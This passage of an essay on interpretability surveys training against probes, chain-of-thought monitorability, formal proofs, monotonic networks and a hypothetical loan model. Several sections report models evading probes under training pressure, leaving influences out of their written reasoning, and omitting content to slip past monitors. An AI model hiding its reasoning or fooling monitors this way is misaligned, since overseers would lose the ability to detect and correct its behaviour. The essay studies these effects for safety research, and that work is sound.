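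To see how strong this effect could be, suppose 5 out of 100 proposed methods remove hidden complexity and the other 95 only relocate it. If the usual tests catch 80% of the failures, 19 bad methods pass along with the 5 good ones, so about four in five accepted methods are bad. A second test that also catches 80%, and whose mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, cuts the 19 to about 4. Nobody knows the true proportions, but this possibility is a reason to distrust a method that has passed only its inventors' tests.

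### Training on interpretability signals

The dispute became practical in February 2026, when Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposed using interpretability tools to guide training. The tools include *probes*, small classifiers that use a model's activations to estimate whether something, such as a false claim, is present.

The standard objection to training on interpretability signals is that it makes the interpretability tool unreliable. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes two versions of this objection. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". In 2025 the blogger thezvi called training on such signals "the most forbidden technique" and argued that developers should train only on a model's final output, because they need the interpretability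 tool to detect misbehavior.

Suppose a probe correctly flags 20% of a model's statements as false, and training against the probe reduces the flagged share to 5%. If people then check the statements by hand and find that 12% are still false, only 8 points of the 15-point drop were a real improvement. The probe also now misses more than half of the false statements.

Goodfire accepts that naive versions fail in this way. One of its examples is a text that does simple arithmetic in the style of a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic and also starts talking like a pirate. Interpretability tools can split each update to the weights into labelled parts, so a developer might try to delete the pirate part and keep the rest. According to Goodfire, simple deletion fails because the training text still rewards pirate speech, and the model finds another way to produce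 it. Goodfire says other algorithms can make the selection without "fighting backprop", meaning without opposing what the data is teaching. (Backprop, or backpropagation, is the calculation that determines how to adjust each weight.)

The main evidence comes from an experiment on false claims in *Features as Rewards* (2026). One probe marks the claims in a model's answer. When another probe flags a claim as probably false, the model attempts a correction, which further probes grade. Reinforcement learning uses those grades as rewards, making highly rewarded behaviour more common. The grading probes read activations from a frozen copy of the model, so training can raise the grades only by changing the text the model writes, not by changing how the activations represent that text.

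Goodfire reports that the method reduced false claims and held up over billions of tokens of training. The probe also still worked on the trained model's activations. This is encouraging, but the frozen copy only moves the pressure on the measurement to the text. A correction could in principle score well on the frozen copy and still be wrong. People can check factual claims against the world, but they have no comparable check on a model's reasons for an action.

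*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) found that the effect of training against a probe depends on the training method. When the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers, the training could strengthen the signal that the probe detects. When it learned from toxic text with a penalty for activating the probe, it partly evaded the probe, and the penalty worked no better than simpler methods. This fits Goodfire's principle, because the toxic text trained the model towards the behaviour that the penalty opposed. New probes trained afterwards were highly accurate under both methods, so the models still represented toxicity in a form that a simple classifier could find.

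That recovery might not be possible if developers replaced the probe repeatedly during training. Each new probe would add pressure to remove the information from wherever it next appeared, and the model could end up with activations that no probe of that type can read.

Goodfire proposes preserving an independent test by using tools that need little compute during training and reserving different, more compute-intensive ones for testing. It says its proposals are hypothetical and would need extensive testing before use on a leading model. It also acknowledges that many tools rest on the same assumptions about how networks represent things, so they could miss the same things. One critic argued that choosing which parts of an update to keep would help only if developers understood all the parts, since training pressure would otherwise shift to those they didn't understand.

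Byrnes thinks the objection is right about straightforward training of language models, but not about every possible AI. He uses compassion as an example. People can feel bad when they learn that a distant friend is suffering, so the human brain must contain something that turns a belief into a reward signal. In Byrnes's account, that signal changes what people want, while their beliefs change mostly as they learn to predict what happens. An AI built this way would have a detector that reads its beliefs and a reward that adjusts only its desires, so the reward would never directly alter what the detector reads.

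Byrnes soon qualified this by saying that if the system happened to try a form of deception that the detector missed, the reward would still make that form more common, although the reward wouldn't directly create new forms in the beliefs. He also thinks that human social instincts are less reliable than they seem in theory, and he calls the approach only "not-obviously-doomed". A commenter suggested applying the reward only to the weights responsible for desires, but it isn't clear that a language model has such weights or that a developer could create them without making the model less capable.

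Another commenter described a design that leaves the model's weights unchanged. An automated process improves the model's written instructions, then people read them and edit or reject them. The design forces everything the system learns during the process into the text. This works only as long as people understand the instructions as well as the model does, and it doesn't show how the network carries them out.

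The objection applies when training can change what the detector reads, the unwanted behaviour still improves the score, and the developer has no other way to check. Goodfire would be right if the model can drop the behaviour more easily than disguise it, and if a tool not used in training confirms the improvement. Byrnes's defence depends on a separation between beliefs and desires that he says language models don't have.

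### Written reasoning

Many language models work through a problem in writing before answering, producing a text called a *chain of thought*. Developers use other AI systems to check this text for signs of misbehaviour. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called this monitoring a new opportunity for safety but warned that it might be fragile.

The text is an interpretable form, but it doesn't constrain the rest of the network. A model produces each token with one pass through its layers, so it can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before it has to write something. Suppose one pass can do 10 steps. A problem that takes 100 steps in sequence then needs ten passes, and the first nine each produce a token before the answer. The architecture therefore limits how much the model can do without writing, but it doesn't make the written tokens describe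 the steps.

In 2025, Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to test questions and checked whether their written reasoning mentioned the hints. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Zaman and Srivastava later found that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful on other measures. The low percentages therefore show that written reasoning often leaves out something that influenced the answer, but they probably overstate how often it is misleading.

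Models can also now take more reasoning steps without writing them down. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a technical report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that make models possible to monitor. They found many of them weakening, some faster than they had expected. One test measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing any working. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with an estimated maximum of about 6 minutes for earlier models.

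Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and gave no figure for how often models do it in ordinary use. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

An OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), links the ability to reason without writing to *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge collection of text. Models that predicted text better after this stage, as measured by lower perplexity, also reasoned better without writing. Some changes to the architecture also improved this ability. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports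 that OpenAI recently began letting its models compute for longer before each token. In the example above, running the layers four times per token would cut the ten passes to three.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that the two go together and asks all the leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models. This is a correlation across a small number of models that also differ in other ways. It has a plausible explanation, however, since predicting the next token of a worked solution rewards a network for doing some of the working internally.

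The history of OpenAI's models suggests that the way a developer gains capability affects how much of a model's reasoning stays visible. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the logarithm of perplexity for successive models, measured on the company's own code. The figure was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a recent model at about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that the figure hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved enormously. Most of that progress came from later stages of training and from written reasoning, which people could read. The large improvement in pretraining and the jump in unwritten reasoning both came in 2026.

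Models can still reason in visible text, but doing so can take more computation. The Russian business magazine Инк describes earlier OpenAI research in which a fairly small model with long written reasoning sometimes matched a stronger model that wrote little. The small model was easier to monitor but needed more computation.

Reinforcement learning has had no consistent effect on how well models control their written reasoning. In March 2026, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported a study in which most models followed instructions about the content of their reasoning less than 10% of the time. Larger openly available models did better, but more reinforcement learning cut the rate more than tenfold. By the autumn, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, GPT-6 Astra followed such instructions more than half the time when its reasoning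 was fairly short. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase this control. They call this control an imperfect proxy for how hard a model is to monitor. In some of their tests, according to Инк, models with more control were no better at getting past a monitor.

### What would show that relocation grows with capability

A model that can solve a 40-minute problem without writing may still write out the steps when allowed to, and depend on them. The ability doesn't by itself show that any work has moved out of the written reasoning. To show relocation, researchers would have to find work that used to depend on the written reasoning and no longer does.

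Researchers could train a series of models under the same constraint and on the same data, each with ten times as much computation as the last, and measure the performance of each whole model and of its readable part alone. If the whole models were right on 70%, 80% and 90% of the tests and the readable parts on 65%, 70% and 72%, the gap would grow from 5 points to 18. If the readable parts instead scored 65%, 77% and 89%, the gap would shrink from 5 points to 1.

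A growing gap could also mean that the larger models had learned new skills outside the readable form while the old ones stayed inside it. Testing every model on tasks that the smallest one already did readably would show whether the old skills had moved outside it too. The researchers would need a second series of models trained without the constraint, to distinguish the effect of training pressure from that of size, and tests that were not used in training. Running the experiment once with a structural limit and once with a penalty would show whether the hidden share levels off under the limit and keeps growing under the penalty.

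Existing evidence falls well short of this. CycleGAN's hidden patterns worked at fainter levels as training continued, but those were two small networks with a loss that required more information than a map can hold. The trend in unwritten reasoning covers much more capable models, but their developers changed the data, architecture and later training along with the amount of computation. The weight-sparse transformers even suggest the opposite, since widening them at a fixed number of connections improved their predictions and made their circuits smaller. That result depends on the pruning method that Drori criticised, so it isn't conclusive either.

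## Deciding what the constraint guarantees

A developer who calls a loan model interpretable could mean any of four things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

- The model has a stated structure, such as twelve concept scores that feed a single weighted sum. Someone can confirm this by reading the code and weights of the version in use.
- Its outputs satisfy a stated property, for example that a higher income never lowers the score. Testing can find violations, but ruling them out takes a proof or a check of every possible input.
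- Its parts mean what their names say. This takes comparisons with the world, such as the label tests described earlier, because no theorem about the model's arithmetic connects a node named "steady income" to anyone's income.
- A person can predict what it will do. This takes an experiment in which people commit to a prediction before they see the output.

The claim about structure is the easiest to check, unless the model runs on the seller's computers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) explains that a provider could route requests to a cheaper model, and that an outside evaluator can't confirm that the model it tested is the one customers get. FlashProve produces a cryptographic proof that a specific language model generated a specific reply. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds for a 1,024-token request,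 but producing proofs adds about 72-fold overhead per GPU. A lender with a small model can avoid the problem by running the model on its own computers.

### Proving that a paddle never misses

Bastani and colleagues extracted decision trees from game-playing networks mainly to prove properties of the trees. Their toy version of Pong illustrates what a proof needs. A ball bounces off the top and sides of the screen, and the paddle at the bottom has to hit it. The property to prove is that the paddle never misses.

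That is a statement about an endless game, so Bastani and colleagues instead proved a finite one, that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen returns there within 40 steps. The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves at least one unit vertically per step, so a trip down and up takes at most 40 steps. The same argument applies after each return, so the game never ends.

Within each region of the screen, both the game and the tree follow linear formulas. The researchers could therefore write all the steps as linear inequalities, add the condition that the ball doesn't come back, and have a solver look for numbers that satisfy them all. Any solution is a losing game, and if there is no solution, the property holds. The solver first found the losing game near the edge of the screen. After the researchers added a question to the tree, the solver found no losing games. Making the paddle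 one unit longer without changing the tree also worked, so the guarantee depends on both the tree and its environment.

The proof assumes no friction, perfect bounces, a ball that starts in the upper half and a vertical speed that never drops below one unit per step. For the real Atari game, the researchers had no formulas for how the game behaves, so they couldn't prove that the tree never loses. Instead they checked a weaker property, measuring how much the inputs could change without changing the tree's move. This took under three seconds at each of five randomly chosen moments in the game. A leading tool for networks, applied to a separately trained network, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of those moments and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour.

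Their other task was balancing a pole on a moving cart. The proof that the pole stays up covers only the first ten steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics. The researchers also wanted to prove that a controller would bring the cart and pole back to rest. The extracted tree and the original network both had perfect scores, but neither was stable in this sense, because the score only required keeping the pole up. The researchers had to copy a different controller to get a provably stable tree. A perfect test score is poor evidence for any property the score doesn't measure.

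A proof also does not make a tree predictable, because a solver can check a tree too deep for a person to work through.

### A score that can never fall

A lender might want to guarantee that raising an applicant's income, with everything else unchanged, never lowers the score. A score $f$ with this property is *monotonic* in income:

$$\text{if } x \le x', \text{ then } f(x) \le f(x').$$

For a weighted sum, this only requires that the weight on income isn't negative. A network can also be built to guarantee it. If every weight is zero or positive, raising an input can't lower any neuron's sum, and a ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers. So no value can fall in any layer, including the output. An input that should lower the score, such as debt, goes in with a minus sign.

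With only ReLUs and non-negative weights, however, the score can rise only at a steady or increasing rate, so the network couldn't learn that the first $10,000 of savings matters more than the tenth. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) describes a network that avoids this limit by taking the minimum of several branches. For example, the smaller of $2x$ and $x + 5$ rises by 2 per unit until $x = 5$ and by 1 afterwards. The paper proves that this design is always monotonic and can approximate any continuous monotonic function whose slopes are bounded.

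That is good for capability, but it also means the constraint does very little to make the network readable. Even with the property proven, the lender's network could have a million weights, and nobody might know why one applicant scored 20 points more than another.

A designer could also train an ordinary network with a penalty for violations, which by itself guarantees nothing. In *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, Liu, Han and Zhang (2020) trained a network this way, solved an optimisation problem to prove whether it violated the property anywhere, and repeated the process with a larger penalty until no violation remained. A stronger learner can't evade this check as it might evade a probe, because the check covers every possible input. *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020), which mentions loan decisions as a use, instead enforces the property each time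 the finished network makes a prediction.

Monotonicity also guarantees only that raising income while everything else stays the same won't lower the score. A model that ignores income therefore satisfies it. An applicant who earns more by changing jobs might still lose points, because the new job also resets "years with current employer".

### Cheaper proofs

According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), proving security properties of software used to take years of expert effort. Until recently, that would have been a good reason to expect few proofs. But in October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a software verification company, announced that the AI model Claude had proved such properties for 123 open-source software libraries.

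The property to prove came from tests that developers had already written. These small programs feed random data into the libraries to see whether they crash, and Claude turned them into mathematical statements about every input. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 such programs, inputs under 64 MB, and a model of one type of processor and operating system. The work also uncovered bugs that random testing had missed for years. One appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* (2026).

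"The program doesn't crash" and "a higher income never lowers the score" are easy to state precisely, but nobody has a comparable formula for "this applicant's income is steady", let alone for "this decision is fair". Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes choosing what to prove and how to model the environment. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, adds that people mean different things by "formally verified", and that such systems can still have bugs. Easier proofs should make claims about outputs much more common, but they do little to support claims about what a concept means.

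### How hard it is to answer questions about a model

Even when the whole model is visible, a simple question about one decision can take an impractical amount of computation to answer. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) therefore called one type of model more interpretable than another, for a given question, if the question is computationally easier to answer for the first type.

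Their models take yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. Consider a loan model that gives 4 points for a steady job, 3 for no missed payments, 2 for savings and 1 for a long-standing address, and approves anyone with at least 6. An applicant with all four has 10 points. Barceló and colleagues' questions, applied to this applicant, are:

- *Minimum change required:* could changing at most $k$ inputs change the decision? For $k = 1$ the answer is no, since losing the steady job still leaves 6 points. For $k = 2$ it is yes.
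- *Check sufficient reason:* does a given set of facts settle the decision, whatever the other inputs are? The job and the payment record do, because they are worth 7 points together.
- *Minimum sufficient reason:* is there a set of at most $k$ facts that settles the decision? For $k = 2$ there is, and for $k = 1$ there isn't.
- *Count completions:* if only some inputs are known, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to approval? If all we know is that someone has a steady job, the answer is 6 out of 8.

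The difficulty of each question depends on the type of model:

| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | P | P | NP-complete |
| Check sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Count completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A question is in *P* if some algorithm always answers it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size, such as its square. For an *NP-complete* question, a "yes" is quick to verify given an example that proves it, but no known algorithm finds such an example quickly in every case. The same is true of a "no" to a *coNP-complete* question. A $\Sigma_2^p$-complete question is probably harder still, because even checking a proposed answer can be a coNP-complete problem. *#P-complete* questions involve counting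 the solutions to a problem instead of finding one, and theorists believe they are harder than any of the others.

These questions are hard to answer quickly for every network because networks can represent any logical formula. If $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1, a ReLU neuron computes "not $x$" as $\max(0, 1 - x)$ and "$x$ and $y$" as $\max(0, x + y - 1)$, and any formula can be built by combining such neurons. A method that quickly answered these questions for every network would therefore also solve notoriously hard problems in logic.

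Neither trees nor linear models are better overall. In a linear model, you can find the shortest reason for a decision by sorting the inputs by their points and taking the largest ones. In a tree, the path to the answer always gives a sufficient reason, but not necessarily the shortest. Suppose a tree splits first on home ownership and then, on both branches, on missed payments, and anyone who has missed some is refused. The path for a refused homeowner contains two facts, although the missed payments alone are enough. In a tree with hundreds of nodes, finding the shortest reason can be very hard. Counting is harder for linear models than for trees, but Barceló and colleagues show that it is quick if the weights are small whole numbers, and that a good approximation is always quick.

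These results describe the worst case, and questions about a particular trained network may be much easier to answer. They also measure time relative to the model's size, which favours trees. The tree for a majority of 15 inputs had 12,870 leaves, so an algorithm that is fast relative to the tree's size may still do more work than a relatively slower one on a small network. The results also concern difficulty for a computer, not a person, and Barceló and colleagues say that their definition doesn't settle what interpretability is. Still, the table supports a useful distinction for concept models. Many questions about the last step, from concepts to decision, are easy to answer, while the same questions about the whole path from documents to decision may be intractable.

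### Simple rules with unpredictable results

Barbiero and colleagues define a model as interpretable to a particular user if the user, reasoning from the same inputs, reaches the same result as the model. Checking every input is usually impractical, since even 100 black-or-white pixels have $2^{100}$ combinations, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, though twelve yes-or-no concepts have only 4,096. Researchers can instead test people on a random sample. If someone correctly predicts the model's result in all 300 sampled cases, their error rate on cases of the same kind is below 1%, at 95% confidence.

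A short rule doesn't guarantee a good result on such a test. The Collatz rule, for example, halves a number if it is even, and triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. Repeating the rule takes 10 steps to reach 1 from 26 and 18 steps from 28. From 27 it takes 111 steps, and the numbers climb as high as 9,232 on the way.

Anyone who can multiply by three can carry out each of those steps, so the rule is fully readable. But a reader who hasn't worked through the sequence has no obvious way to tell that 27 will behave so differently from its neighbours. If a loan model approved applicants whose sequence took an odd number of steps, every decision would have a complete and correct explanation that nobody could use to predict the next one. A reply to Wyeth's *Glass box learners want to be black box* argues that transparent structure may not give transparent behaviour, since very simple systems can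 behave in complicated ways, and that self-modification makes this worse.

### Restricting how a model is built

The Collatz rule also came up in the replies to Byrnes's 2025 question about what a readable AI could look like. One reader answered with a principle from security engineering, that people make complex things secure by restricting how they build them rather than by trying to secure them afterwards. Proving that a program is secure can be fairly easy if the programmer used a suitable language and well-understood patterns, but it can be close to impossible for an arbitrary program downloaded from the internet.

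This reader used the Collatz rule to show how bad the problem can get. Nobody at the time could prove that every starting number eventually reaches 1, despite enormous effort, and a messy system could easily contain a similar puzzle by accident. The proposed solution was to use methods that never produce such puzzles. Other readers objected that mathematicians had proved quite a lot about the rule, and that computers had checked every starting number up to $2^{71}$. A program that only starts from 64-bit numbers will therefore always reach 1, provided it has room for the larger numbers along the way. This supports the original argument more than it weakens it, because the guarantee depends on restricting the inputs.

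Byrnes agreed with the principle and gave a simpler example. It is very easy to write a program that will definitely stop, but nobody can even guess whether some existing programs will.

Wyeth predicts that even a short, elegant learning algorithm would end up looking like noise, which seems to support the opposite conclusion. Wyeth doubts that starting from such an algorithm makes the result any safer, and it might not even make it easier to tell what the system is optimising. The training objective of today's language models is already simple to state, but Wyeth doesn't think it fully describes what the trained models are optimising.

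Both can be right, because they are about restrictions on different things. Elegant training code restricts the training procedure but may still let it produce almost any model, whereas requiring non-negative weights restricts the model itself. If the procedure resets every negative weight to zero after each update, the network stays monotonic throughout training, whatever else it learns. A restricted method should therefore be judged by the properties that every model it can produce must have. A short learning algorithm may not guarantee any useful ones.

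A restriction can also rule out one kind of failure but not others. One of Wyeth's readers thought a well-understood design could block particular failures, but pointed out that "safe" means blocking all of them. The reader added that understanding a system often just means knowing how it will fail.

Some of Byrnes's readers recalled an older and much more ambitious hope of proving that a self-improving AI would keep its original goals even after its knowledge had become unreadable. One of them thought this could never have worked without an AI strong enough to help with the proofs, and that such help was nearly available. The 2026 software proofs support the claim about AI help, but they don't show how to write down the goals.

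### A loan model and its claims

Suppose a seller offers a lender a model with named concepts. A neural network reads each application and its bank statements and answers twelve yes-or-no questions, such as whether income is steady. The model then adds a whole number of points for each favourable answer and approves anyone whose total is above a cutoff. A second network adjusts the total slightly. The figures in the table are invented, but the checks are real and a lender could ask for them.

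| Check | Result | Claim the maker may make |
|---|---|---|
| Compare errors on 50,000 past loans | 8.7% wrong, against 8.6% for the best black box | "It is about as accurate as the best model we tried." |
| Read the code and weights | Twelve answers, one sum, one adjusting network | "The points system is readable." |
| Give each applicant another's adjustment | 3% of decisions change | "The adjustment matters in a few cases." |
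| Delete the adjusting network and compare errors again | 9.1% wrong | "Only the twelve answers affect the decision, at a cost of 4 more mistakes per 1,000 loans." |
| Compare the answers with the facts on 2,000 new applications | Eleven answers are reliable; "steady income" is wrong for 29% of the self-employed | "Eleven answers match their names on applications like these." |
| Test for leakage | The answers predict repayment no better than the true facts do | "We found no extra information in the answers." |
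| Have another team repeat the last two checks with tests that training never used | Similar results | "The results don't depend on our own tests." |
| Check the sign of all twelve point values | None is negative | "Changing an answer to a favourable one never turns an approval into a refusal." |
| Ask loan officers to predict 300 decisions | 98% right from the twelve answers, 81% right from the documents | "Staff who see the answers can usually predict the decision." |

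The accuracy figures cover only applicants whom the lender approved in the past, because nobody knows whether the others would have repaid. The guarantee about points also doesn't establish that earning more never counts against an applicant. If an applicant works a lot of overtime one month, the network might classify the income as no longer steady, and the applicant would lose points for having earned more. To rule this out, the maker would have to prove that the network that reads the bank statements never responds to higher earnings in this way.

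The same gap affects advice to people who were refused. The lender can easily tell that an applicant would have been approved if two of the answers had been different. But finding the smallest change to the applicant's finances that would change those answers requires analyzing the network, which may be very hard.

If the maker retrains the model, the sum of twelve answers and the non-negative points still hold without another test, because they are structural limits. The figures for accuracy, labels, leakage and prediction describe the old version, so the maker has to measure them again.
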